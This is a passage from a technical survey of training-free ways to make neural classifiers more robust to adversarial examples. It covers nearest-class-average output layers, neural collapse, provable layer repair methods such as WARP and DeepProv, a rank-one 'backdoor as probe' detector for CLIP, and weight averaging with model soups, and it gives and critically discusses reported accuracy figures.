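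Leaving out the division can also reduce accuracy. Suppose feature 1 has mean 2y and standard deviation 4, while feature 2 has mean y and standard deviation 0.5. The most accurate weights rely mainly on feature 2 and give 98.0% clean accuracy, or 85.6% when an attacker can shift each feature by 0.5. The nearest-average weights, proportional to (2, 1), rely mainly on the noisier feature 1 and give 73.4% clean accuracy, or 66.9% under the same attack. The edit suits features that vary about equally within a class. Snell and colleagues could train their feature extractor to produce such features, and they suggest that this is why the simple rule works well for them, but someone editing a finished network can't change its features.

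### Neural collapse

Ordinary training may already produce suitable features if it runs for long enough. Many networks classify every training image correctly well before training ends. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens after that point in 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven datasets. They found four changes, which they call neural collapse:

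1. The features of each class's training images gather at the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from their common centre μ_G, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With C classes the cosine of the angle approaches −1/(C − 1), which is as far apart as C vectors can all be. For ten classes the angle is 96.4 degrees.
3. The output weights line up with these centred averages.
4. The network's predictions approach those of the nearest-average rule.

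When collapse is complete, replacing the weights does not change the predicted class for any feature vector, including any that an attacker can produce. The learned weights are then w_c = a(μ_c − μ_G) for some constant a, so the difference between two classes' weights is a(μ_c − μ_j). The new layer's difference, 2(μ_c − μ_j), points in the same direction, and both layers' boundaries pass midway between the averages. The edit can therefore affect a network only to the extent that its weights have not collapsed onto the class averages.

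Papyan and colleagues also reported that networks became more robust as collapse progressed, and listed this as a benefit of collapse. If that effect were large, a collapsed network would not need the weight edit.

### How class averages fare under attack

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11, an older convolutional network, for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The standard networks showed neural collapse on ordinary training images, as expected, and random noise of the same size hardly changed it, but their accuracy under attack was zero.

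Su and colleagues then found that the attacked features had moved close to another class's average, deviating from its direction by only a small angle. When the attacker chose the wrong class in advance, the attack succeeded on every image and the features again ended up close to the chosen class's direction.

This suggests the edit would do little to protect standard networks. A nearest-average classifier puts its boundary halfway between two class averages, and the attack moved the features roughly all the way from one average to the other, so shifting the boundary somewhat would not have stopped it.

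The features of adversarially trained networks also collapsed, but here the attacked training images clustered around the same class averages as the unmodified ones. A nearest-average classifier on these features is therefore robust on the training images. The original output layer agrees with this classifier, so it is equally robust there and the edit gains nothing. On test images, the attacked features did not collapse, and robust accuracy was below 40%.

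TRADES was the exception. Networks trained with it were robust without collapsing, and the measures of how far they were from collapse were about ten times as large as after adversarial training. The edit has more room to change predictions there, for better or worse. (Averages taken from the early layers of standard networks classified about 40% of the attacked images correctly, although the attack was not aimed at them.)

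*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* comes closer to testing the edit itself, because it compares three classifiers on the same frozen features: the original linear layer, a linear support vector machine and a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest of its prototypes, one per class. The prototype classifier is equivalent to a linear layer, so the three differ only in their weights and biases. With features from ordinary training on CIFAR-10, all three had clean accuracies of about 79%, within 0.4 points of each other.

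The prototype classifier was the most robust of the three under a one-step attack on all three datasets. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation also needed larger ones to fool it. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 length was 1.57 for the prototype classifier and 0.91 for each of the other two. On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier required clearly larger perturbations than the linear classifiers, but its average was still only 0.194, well within the customary budget of 0.5. Under PGD on MNIST, the accuracy of all three fell to almost zero by ε = 0.2.

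The prototypes in this study came from gradient descent, so the method isn't training-free. The attacker also maximised a different loss against the prototype classifier than against the other two, which may explain some of the prototype classifier's advantage. Writing a nearest-average edit as a linear layer avoids this mismatch, because the edited layer can then be attacked exactly like the original.

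Nearest-neighbour classification compares an image with individual training images instead of class averages. *THAT* (2021) reports results for a ResNet-152 with an extra set of outputs trained to place similar images close together. Classifying by the 50 nearest neighbours gave 15.08% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 10.71% under 500 steps, compared with 0.66% for the network's ordinary classifier. But this method requires specially trained features and a search through stored training images, so it isn't an edit to W.

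### The sensitivity argument

Wang attributes the difference between the two kinds of classifier to how much an attack changes each class score relative to its original size. If the attack moves the features by η, a linear score changes by the fraction |w_c·η| / |w_c·φ(x)|, while a distance changes by at most the fraction ‖η‖ / ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖. In high-dimensional spaces, most pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular, so w_c·φ(x) is close to zero for most classes and even a small change is relatively large. The distance to a class centre is seldom close to zero, so its relative change is usually smaller.

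Wang derives a sufficient condition for the linear score to be more sensitive, and shows that it almost always holds for randomly oriented features when there are enough dimensions. Real features are not randomly oriented, so Wang also measured the angles in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Features were on average 66.8 degrees from their own class's weight vector and 90.0 degrees from those of other classes. The condition still held for most of the modelled angles.

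The calculation is correct, but relative change in a single score doesn't determine whether the prediction changes. A rival class's score can double from 0.1 to 0.2 and still be far below a winning score of 10. Adding 100 to every class score would make all the relative changes tiny without altering any decision. Much of the apparent steadiness of distances arises this way, because each distance includes the length of φ(x), which is the same for every class. Snell and colleagues' derivation shows that a nearest-average classifier makes the same decisions as a certain linear layer, so it can be more robust only if its weights happen to be better, not merely because it uses distances. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers individual scores and leaves their effect on the prediction open.

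The argument therefore depends on the experiments. Wang's opening comparison used two ResNet-34 models with ordinary training, one with a distance-based classifier and one with a linear layer. Under a gradient attack from AutoAttack, the distance-based model kept high accuracy on CIFAR-10 at perturbations where the linear model's accuracy collapsed. The result is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the output layer if each classifier shaped its own features during training. A single gradient attack also can't rule out gradient masking.

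Wang reports mixed results from simply putting a distance-based classifier on an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, with a WideResNet-28-10, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone. It failed on ImageNet, which Wang attributes to the large number of classes. The simplest variant tested there, which used only the distance rule, lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 76.5% and robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%.

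### Hybrid Prototype Mixing

Wang's proposed remedy, Hybrid Prototype Mixing, uses the linear layer's finer distinctions to adjust the class centres. It works as follows.

1. During fine-tuning, keep a running average of each class's features, using the true labels. These are the dataset-level prototypes.
2. For each batch of images to classify, let the original linear layer guess the labels, and average the features of the images it assigns to each class. These are the batch-level prototypes.
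3. Combine the two sets with a learned linear map.
4. Assign each image to the nearest combined prototype.

All of Wang's main results for this method need adversarial fine-tuning. The feature extractor stays frozen, but the new classifier trains for one pass over CIFAR-10 and two over each of the other datasets, with ten attack steps per update. Wang says that fine-tuning on unmodified images alone also often helped, but gives no figures. The two results for a plain distance-based classifier come closest to a training-free edit, but Wang does not say whether they involved fine-tuning, so none of the reported gains is clearly training-free.

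The table gives percentage accuracy before and after adding the method to adversarially trained networks. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Base model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.9 → 91.8 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, generated images | 93.4 → 92.0 | 71.3 → 72.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, learned attack strategy | 85.3 → 82.8 | 58.0 → 63.6 |
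| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7 → 91.9 | 74.1 → 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 73.1 → 72.9 | 38.6 → 39.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 73.6 → 73.6 | 42.7 → 43.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-20 | 65.9 → 65.9 | 31.5 → 33.3 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.5 → 78.0 | 58.3 → 60.6 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 77.8 → 76.1 | 58.5 → 60.5 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 72.8 → 68.4 | 48.1 → 49.6 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 68.0 → 67.7 | 33.0 → 35.7 |

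Robust accuracy rose for every model, usually by about two points. The smallest gains mean little because Wang used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, so 0.4 points is ten images. Wang also estimates that running the attacks for 40 steps instead of the usual 100 raised all the robust accuracies by about half a point.

Wang fine-tuned the new classifier on adversarial examples but compared it with the original linear layer as published, so some of the improvement may come from the extra adversarial training. Fine-tuning the linear layer in the same way would have shown how much. In Wang's tests on the Swin-L network, removing the dataset-level prototypes cut the gain from 2.3 points to 0.1, and removing the learned map cut it to 0.5. Most of the gain therefore depends on the learned map, which has to be trained.

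Even after fine-tuning, the batch-level prototypes that replace the output weights change with every batch, so the prediction for one image can depend on the other images in its batch. The guessed labels also change abruptly, which obstructs gradient attacks, so Wang tested the method with an alternative built for the purpose, the Mixed Surrogate Attack.

### Spreading the class weights apart

An older line of work tried to arrange the output weights directly. *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* starts from the idea that an attacker has to rotate the features from one class's region into another's, which should be harder when the weight vectors are further apart. For C weight vectors of equal length s, with at least C − 1 features, the paper proves that the smallest angle between any two is largest when

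w_c·w_j = −s²/(C − 1) for every pair of classes.

This is the same arrangement that appears in neural collapse, and the method adds a training loss term that penalizes departures from it. The resulting WideResNet-34-10 had 94.10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.40% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The second figure is nearly five points higher than the AutoAttack accuracy of the much larger network at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, so gradient masking is a likelier explanation than real robustness. The method also applies tanh before the output layer, which weakens gradients because tanh is almost flat for large inputs.

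*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) describes a more recent approach that merges the weights and class prototypes into one set of parameters during training. In both approaches, the feature extractor can adapt to the weights.

Imposing the equal-angle arrangement afterwards is easy and needs no images. The first step is to subtract the average row of W from every row, which changes no decision. The second is to compute the singular value decomposition of the result and set its C − 1 nonzero singular values to the same number. The new rows have equal lengths and equal angles between them.

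There is little reason to expect this to help, however. If two weight vectors have equal lengths and equal biases, turning both outwards by the same amount doesn't move the boundary between their classes. Widening the angle from 40 to 96 degrees this way more than doubles the difference between the two scores, but the boundary stays where it was. With more classes, some boundaries do move, but not necessarily to better places. The argument for wide angles depends on each class's features being in the middle of its region, and only training can move them there. With fixed features, it makes more sense to put the boundaries midway between the class averages, as the nearest-average rule does.

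Setting the weights at equal angles is also not enough to make a network robust when the features do fit that arrangement. The weight-penalty paper reports results for an earlier method, MMC, that fixed the weights at equal angles and trained the features to match. A ResNet-32 trained this way had 36.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD and 24.80% under fifty. Su and colleagues' standard networks reached nearly the same geometry through ordinary training, and PGD fooled them on every image.

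## Solving for the smallest weight change that corrects known adversarial examples

Projection and class averages both start from statistics over the training set, whereas researchers in software repair start from a list of inputs that the network gets wrong. They treat each one as a bug and look for the smallest weight change that corrects them all. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) do this one layer at a time with a solver, which either finds the smallest change to that layer that corrects every listed input or proves that no such change exists. They also want a repair to carry over to similar inputs and leave other behaviour alone, but the guarantee covers only the listed inputs.

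### Repairing one image in the output layer

An editor can repair the output layer exactly because the logits are linear in its weights. Suppose a listed image has features φ and belongs to class c. The requirement is that

(w_c − w_j)·φ + b_c − b_j ≥ m for every other class j,

where the margin m is a small positive number that rules out ties. The edit does not alter the feature extractor, so φ is a fixed list of numbers and each requirement is a linear inequality in the weights. Minimising the sum of the absolute weight changes, or the largest of them, is then a linear program. Minimising the sum of their squares is a quadratic program. Standard software solves both.

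Written as an output layer, the classifier in the two-feature example has rows (1, 2.5) and (−1, −2.5), and the gap between the two logits uses their difference, (2, 5). An image of class +1 with features (0.9, 0.2) has a gap of 2.8. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.5 moves it to (0.4, −0.3), where the gap is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, so the classifier gets it wrong. The editor asks for a gap of at least 0.3. If d is the change in the weight difference, the requirement is

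0.4d₁ − 0.3d₂ ≥ 1.

The shortest such d points along the features (0.4, −0.3), since any perpendicular part would add length without changing the gap. The squared length of the features is 0.25, so d = (0.4, −0.3)/0.25 = (1.6, −1.2). Splitting d equally between the rows gives (1.8, 1.9) and (−1.8, −1.9), and the gap becomes 3.6 × 0.4 − 3.8 × 0.3 = 0.3. Minimising the sum of absolute changes would change only the first weight, with d = (2.5, 0).

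This one repair raises accuracy under attack across all images from 74.9% to 87.7% and lowers clean accuracy from 98.7% to 98.5%. It generalizes so well because the attacker shifts every image of a class in the same direction.

Other repairs make the classifier worse. An ordinary image of class +1 with features (−0.8, 0.3) has a gap of −0.1 under the original weights. Repairing only this image, again to a gap of 0.3, changes the weights to (1.56, 5.16) and reduces accuracy under attack to 66.4%. If the list contains both images, the nearest weights that meet the requirement for each are (−1.5, −3), which classify those two images correctly but misclassify 98.7% of ordinary images. If the editor also requires that an average image of class +1, with features (2, 0.2), stay correct, there is no solution.

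Real output layers have hundreds of features, so an edit can easily correct every image on a short list. If the images' feature vectors are linearly independent, which is possible when there are no more images than features, then for any choice of logits some W produces them. A perfect repair rate on a short list is therefore weak evidence for an edit, and accuracy on unseen inputs is much more informative.

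### Repairing an earlier layer

Earlier layers are harder to repair because of the activation functions between layers. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Changing the weights before a unit can therefore switch it on or off as well as change the value it passes on, so the network's output is no longer linear in those weights. Finding a repair for even one such layer is NP-hard.

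Sotoudeh and Thakur get round this by keeping two copies of the network. The first has the original weights and determines which units are on. The second computes the values, using the first copy's on/off pattern in place of its own. The solver edits one layer of the second copy, so the pattern for each input never changes, and the output is exactly

N(x) + JΔ,

where Δ is the change to the layer's weights and J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those weights. The repair is again a linear program. For other activation functions, the second copy uses a straight-line approximation to the function at the first copy's value, and the result is still exact.

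The worked example is a small network N with one input and one output, where N(0.5) = −0.5 and N(1.5) = −1. The repair must bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. Changing two first-layer weights by Δ₂ and Δ₃ and a bias by Δ₄ makes the outputs −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ and −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄. The repair with the smallest sum of absolute changes is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

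But the repaired network's output can jump. In this example, one unit switches on at x = 1. Before the repair, its value there was zero, so the output changed continuously. After the repair, its value there is 1.13, and the output jumps from −1.6 to −0.47. Near such a jump, an attacker can change the output a lot with a tiny perturbation. Repairs to the output layer avoid this problem and don't need a second copy.

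### What repaired networks do on unseen inputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur first repaired SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet network that they had cut down to nine classes. Before the repair, its clean accuracy was 93.6%, but it classified only 18.6% of 752 "natural adversarial examples" correctly. These are unmodified photographs that ImageNet networks often misclassify, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. With up to 400 photographs, the solver found a repair in each of the ten layers tried. With all 752, it found a repair in seven of the layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on the last.

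Editing a single layer to correct the full list lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points in the best layer and 58.8 in the worst, and editing later layers generally lowered it less. Fine-tuning the whole network until it classified every listed photograph correctly lowered clean accuracy by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test whether these repairs carried over to new photographs, because the listed ones have no common fault.

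One test repaired a three-layer network for handwritten digits that had 96.5% accuracy on clear digits and 19.5% on foggy ones. The inputs to correct were all the points on 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to its foggy version, and the repair guaranteed the right answer at every point. Each line contains infinitely many points, but a ReLU network is linear wherever the on/off pattern of its units stays the same, so the solver only has to check the ends of each linear piece.

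In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) used actual adversarial examples, made with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, at ε = 0.05. They solved for each class separately to keep the problem small. For the output layer, they picked the five most suspicious weights in the class's row, meaning those that carried more signal on failing inputs than on correct ones. They then solved for changes to these weights that corrected five failing inputs and kept a sample of others correct. For a hidden layer, they solved for weight changes that gave the failing inputs the on/off pattern typical of correctly classified images.

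The table gives percentage accuracy before and after repair on inputs that were not in the list, except where only the change is available.

| Network and fault | Layer repaired | Faulty inputs | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fog | Second of three | 19.5 → 62.4 | 96.5 → 94.1 |
| Digits, fog | Output | 19.5 → 65.5 | 96.5 → 90.6 |
| Digits, FGSM | Last hidden | 28.37 → 32.24 | 97.87 → 93.72 |
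| Digits, FGSM | Output | 28.37 → 38.77 | 97.87 → 94.73 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | Last hidden | +0.34 points | 81.04 → 80.97 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | Output | +0.27 points | 81.04 → 80.77 |

The fog repairs generalized well, presumably because fog changes every digit in a similar way, as the attack does in the two-feature example. Even so, the better of two fine-tuning runs on the same 100 lines gained 60.0 points and lost 3.2.

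The gains against FGSM are much smaller, and on CIFAR-10 they are negligible. They may also overstate robustness, because Usman and colleagues tested on a fixed set of adversarial examples made before the repair. Solving for each class separately weakens the guarantee, because each solution assumes the other classes' scores stay the same, but merging the solutions changes them all. When Usman and colleagues tried longer lists, the solver often found no solution.

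### WARP's three guarantees

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to Transformers that classify text. They argue that the output layer has too few weights to correct a long list of adversarial examples. In the two-class BERT and DistilBERT models they repaired, the output layer has 1,536 weights, while the layer just before it has 589,824.

To edit this larger layer, they use derivatives to approximate each text's logit gap as a linear function of the weight change, solve a quadratic program, and repeat from the new weights until every listed text has the required gap. They do this without a second copy of the network. The method isn't strictly training-free, because before the repair they fine-tune the last two layers for up to 30 steps if this makes the logit gaps more responsive to weight changes.

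WARP offers three guarantees:

- If the procedure converges, every text in the repair list has the right label with a logit gap of at least 1.0. This is certain, because the procedure checks the actual network before it stops.
- Every text in a second list, the "remain set", keeps its previous label with a gap of at least 0.3. This holds only as far as the linear approximation does.
- Each repaired text has a radius within which no perturbation can change its label. The radius is the logit gap divided by 2L, where L is the product of the largest singular values of the last two weight matrices.

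In tests, the approximation failed slightly. On a sentiment task, 2 of 800 remain-set texts for DistilBERT and 14 of 800 for BERT had gaps below 0.3, although all kept their labels. A more basic limit is that the radius applies to the input of the repaired layer, not to the text, so it does not bound what an attacker can achieve by rewording a sentence. The median radius was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT. Random perturbations typically had to be 25 and 400 times larger than the radius, respectively, to change a label, but a deliberate perturbation could be far smaller than a random one.

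On the sentiment task, WARP repaired all 108 listed texts for DistilBERT. Accuracy on 1,207 unseen adversarial texts, made with the same six methods, rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. Of the ordinary texts that the model had classified correctly just before the repair, it still classified 91.4% correctly afterward. BERT's results were similar. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on unseen adversarial texts rose only from 37.4% to 44.1% for DistilBERT and from 39.3% to 47.9% for BERT, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. The adversarial texts came from a fixed public collection, so these figures also do not include attacks on the repaired models.

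The remain set is essential. Without it, the repair raised DistilBERT's accuracy on unseen adversarial texts from 20.9% to 79.5%, but left its accuracy on ordinary sentiment texts at 0.8%. Reversing every answer the model gave just before the repair would have produced almost the same scores, 79.1% and 0%, so the solver had in effect reversed the model's answers, as in the two-feature example. A larger remain set suppressed this. With 2,400 texts, accuracy was 95.8% on ordinary texts and 64.3% on adversarial ones.

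### DeepProv's results by layer

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich et al., 2025) repairs a network's activations rather than its weights. It compares each unit's typical behaviour on ordinary and adversarial images. While the network runs, it then resets units that behave differently under attack to a value typical of ordinary images. The experiments show how much a correction at each layer can help.

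The table gives percentage accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. APGD-DLR is one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. The clean figures are for the repairs based on FGSM.

| Layer repaired | FGSM | PGD | APGD-DLR | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.08 | 7.15 | 2.95 | 87.94 |
| 0 | 14.30 | 11.10 | 3.38 | 86.23 |
| 1 | 21.04 | 21.00 | 3.33 | 85.12 |
| 2 | 35.22 | 13.04 | 16.88 | 84.97 |
| 3 | 45.34 | 60.73 | 25.07 | 85.41 |
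| 4 | 58.19 | 46.21 | 3.47 | 85.13 |
| 5 | 11.72 | 7.59 | 3.33 | 87.72 |
| 6 | 11.60 | 7.49 | 3.49 | 87.73 |
| All | 64.72 | 63.29 | 26.29 | 84.46 |

Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that early layers matter most. That fits the results for their digit network, where repairing the first layer raised accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 65.8%, but in the ResNet-18 the gains were largest in layers 3 and 4. Repairing either of the last two layers did almost nothing.

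The size of the gains is harder to trust. On the ResNet-18, a separate detector decides which images get the repair, so an attacker who evades the detector faces the unrepaired network. Ben Hmida and colleagues also say only that the perturbation budget is at most 0.3. If that applies to CIFAR-10 pixel values between 0 and 1, it is far above the usual 8/255.

### The smallest edit that maps one direction to another

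Sometimes someone editing a layer wants to change its output by y in response to an input direction t, whatever image produces that direction. The edit is then the weight change ΔW with the smallest sum of squared entries that satisfies ΔWt = y.

Each row r_i of ΔW has its own requirement, r_i·t = y_i, and the rows don't affect one another. As in the one-image repair, the shortest row that satisfies it points along t, so r_i = y_i t/‖t‖². Stacking the rows gives

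ΔW = ytᵀ/‖t‖².

This matrix has rank one because every row is a multiple of t. The one-image repair is a special case, with t = (0.4, −0.3) and y = (0.5, −0.5). For any other input h, the edit changes the output by y(t·h)/‖t‖², so it doesn't affect inputs perpendicular to t but does affect those that resemble t. The unattacked image (0.9, 0.2) has t·h = 0.3, so its logit gap rises by 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, from 2.8 to 4.0.

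*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this edit to detect adversarial attacks on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network to make it respond to a secret trigger. In this method, the defender plants a backdoor that responds to adversarial attacks.

They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged the resulting change in the activations at layer 6 of the image encoder. To get t, they kept the part of this average that lies in directions where ordinary images produce little activity. To get y, they started from an arbitrary phrase such as "a white teapot" and chose a direction in the layer's output where activity is similarly low. The edit takes 2.7 milliseconds to compute. Afterward, attacked images usually produce a strong response along y, while ordinary images produce almost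 none.

The edit only flags images that may be adversarial. When an image's response exceeds a threshold, as happens for about 5% of ordinary calibration images, a separate procedure adjusts its pixels in three gradient steps before the model classifies it. Across 16 datasets, the defense raised CLIP's accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm from 1.0% to 52.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. Much of the gain depends on the pixel adjustment, since leaving out its first two steps reduced robust accuracy to 22.3%.

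Wang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on ImageNet. The attacker tried to make the edited model misclassify images while keeping the response along y below the threshold, with a weight β on the second aim.

| β | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% |

The adaptive attack removed almost a third of the robust accuracy. Even the remaining 27.2% is probably an overestimate, because the attack took only ten steps, tried three nonzero values of β and did not account for the pixel adjustment. The perturbation budget was also only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet.

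### Why fixing listed examples may not be enough

The main objection to all these repairs is that an attacker doesn't have to use a listed example. Every CIFAR-10 image has a 3,072-dimensional box of permitted perturbations around it, and correcting one point doesn't necessarily protect the rest of the box, let alone the boxes around other images. In principle, the method that Sotoudeh and Thakur used for lines between clear and foggy images could cover a whole box. But they expect the number of linear pieces to grow roughly as mⁿ for a network with m units and a region with n dimensions, and their experiments only cover regions of up to two dimensions.

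In the WARP results, protection fades with distance from the repaired texts. Hsu and colleagues grouped unseen adversarial texts by their distance from the nearest repaired text, measured in multiples of that text's certified radius. DistilBERT classified 87.8% correctly at 20 to 25 times the radius, 68.6% at 35 to 40 times and 46.8% beyond 50 times. Protection can also depend on the attack. In DeepProv's digit experiments, repairs based on APGD-DLR raised accuracy under that attack from 40.56% to 62.84%, but left accuracy under ordinary PGD at 6.19%.

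Repairs can still generalize when an attack changes many inputs in the same way, as fog does. The average shift that Wang and colleagues measured on ImageNet, for example, helped detect attacks on 15 other datasets. Repairs to the output layer of a standard network seem less likely to generalize, because Su and colleagues found that PGD moves an image's features almost onto another class's average. The repaired layer must classify nearly identical feature vectors differently, so it needs large weights on the small differences that remain. Robust Feature Inference tries to remove these fragile weights.

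An editor could respond by attacking the repaired network, adding the new adversarial examples to the list and solving again. Adversarial training follows the same cycle using gradient steps instead of a solver, but it can also change the feature extractor. When the repair is limited to one layer, each round adds requirements without adding weights, so the requirements may become impossible to satisfy while the attacker can still find new examples. Neither Usman and colleagues nor Hsu and colleagues tried a second round.

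## Training-free changes that reach the whole network

Adversarial training changes every layer of a network, whereas an edit to the output weights can only use the features that the earlier layers produce. Several groups have therefore looked for training-free changes that act throughout the network. Most of these start from an adversarially trained model and either mix it with a standard model, to recover some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training, or adjust it to make it slightly more robust.

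### Averaging the weights of two networks

The simplest way to combine a standard and a robust network of the same architecture is to average their weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_standard + αθ_robust.

The result is one network of the original size, and the user can choose α after training.

If the two networks share a feature extractor and differ only in W and b, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their logits. The two-feature example does this, since its weights (2, 5m) are a weighted average of (2, 5), the most accurate weights, and (2, 0), the weights without the fragile feature. At the midpoint, (2, 2.5), clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are each higher than the average of their values at (2, 5) and (2, 0).

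Whole networks rarely combine so neatly, because hidden units that compute the same thing may be in different positions. Suppose network A computes r(x) − r(−x), where r is the ReLU function, and network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks output x, but their first-layer weights, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), average to zero, as do their output weights, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

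Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) tried this in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* with two copies of ViT-B16, an image Transformer with 86 million weights. They trained one copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other adversarially, then averaged the two. The attack was 40 steps of PGD at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| α (share of the robust network) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
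|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.64% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 78.56% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 43.25% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 1.38% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 28.72% | 8.56% |
| 1 | 76.88% | 56.19% |

Moving the robust network's weights a tenth of the way towards the standard network's lowers both accuracies by about 48 points. At the halfway point, the network does about as well as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Someone who downloads a standard model and a separately trained robust one therefore can't expect to get anything useful by averaging their weights.

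### Soups from a shared start

Averaging works better when the networks share most of their training. A network made by averaging the weights of several related ones is called a model soup. Rebuffi and colleagues made what they call adversarial model soups by training the standard and robust versions together inside one network.

A vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It also receives a classification token, which it learns during training and which is the same for every image. Rebuffi and colleagues gave the network two versions of this token, t_clean for unmodified images and t_adv for adversarial ones, and trained it to minimise

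λ L(x; ψ, t_clean) + (1 − λ) max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ; ψ, t_adv),

where ψ stands for all the shared weights and λ sets the balance between the two kinds of image. To make a soup, the user replaces the token with (1 − α)t_clean + αt_adv.

With λ = 0.4, the network had 83.76% clean accuracy when it used t_clean. With t_adv, it had 78.25% clean accuracy and 52.19% accuracy under PGD. A similar network trained with λ = 0.5 had 0.01% robust accuracy when it used t_clean, so almost all the robustness depends on which token the network receives. The output layer in this design takes only the other tokens as input, so the 768-entry token can affect the answer only through the earlier layers. The same output layer can therefore serve both a robust classifier and one with almost no robustness.

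Between the two ends, clean accuracy falls gradually as α increases, to 83.05% at α = 0.3, 81.49% at 0.5 and 79.74% at 0.7, while robust accuracy rises just as gradually. Averaging the two tokens' predicted probabilities gives better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than averaging the tokens themselves, but requires the network to process each image twice.

Changing α only moves the network along a range that its training has fixed. Even at the robust end, its accuracy under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack is 49.55%, compared with 54.15% for a network trained only on adversarial examples. Going slightly past the robust end, to α = 1.05, raised robust accuracy under PGD by just 0.07 points.

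A soup does not need training from scratch if a robust model is available. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) started with an ℓ∞-robust ViT-B16 and fine-tuned copies of it on unmodified ImageNet images, for between a third of a pass and three passes through the training data. Averaging the original with a fine-tuned copy again gave a smooth trade-off. Short adversarial fine-tuning of a standard network doesn't work well. Robustness is apparently much easier to lose than to gain, so this shortcut is available only to someone who already has a robust model.

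Croce and colleagues also averaged the weights of networks trained to resist attacks in different norms. They adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, then fine-tuned copies against ℓ2 attacks and against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The best soup classified 42.0% of images correctly under all three kinds of attack, compared with 47.2% for a network trained against all three at once.

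Some soups were more robust than any of their component networks. On CIFAR-10, a soup of 90% the ℓ∞ network and 10% its ℓ2 copy resisted ℓ∞ attacks better than the ℓ∞ network alone. The gain seems real, although the ℓ2 copy's ten extra epochs of adversarial training may account for some of it.

### Robust weight signatures

Instead of averaging two networks, one could extract the part of a robust network's weights that makes it robust and add it to a standard network. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, did this for natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. They took the same ImageNet-trained weights as the starting point for two networks, and trained one on ordinary images and the other on images with one type of corruption c. If v_base and v_c are the resulting changes in the weights, the signature is

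RWS_c = v_c − P(v_c),

where P projects onto v_base. This removes the part of the change that training on ordinary images also produces. For example, if v_base = (2, 0) and v_c = (2, 1), the signature is (0, 1). The user then adds α·RWS_c to the standard network's weights. Without the projection, adding α times the difference between the two networks would be ordinary weight interpolation.

The signatures are largest in the early layers, and by default the method uses only the first five. For a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the signatures raised average accuracy over 19 types of corruption from 65.44% to 84.86%. Applying them to every layer gave only 75.35%, and training a separate network for each corruption gave 88.97%. Signatures from one dataset also worked on others. Those from CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 36.76% to 55.65%, nearly as much as CIFAR-100's own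 signatures did.

These results depend on the user knowing which corruption is present and removing the signature when there is no corruption. If the signature stays in place, clean accuracy falls as α rises.

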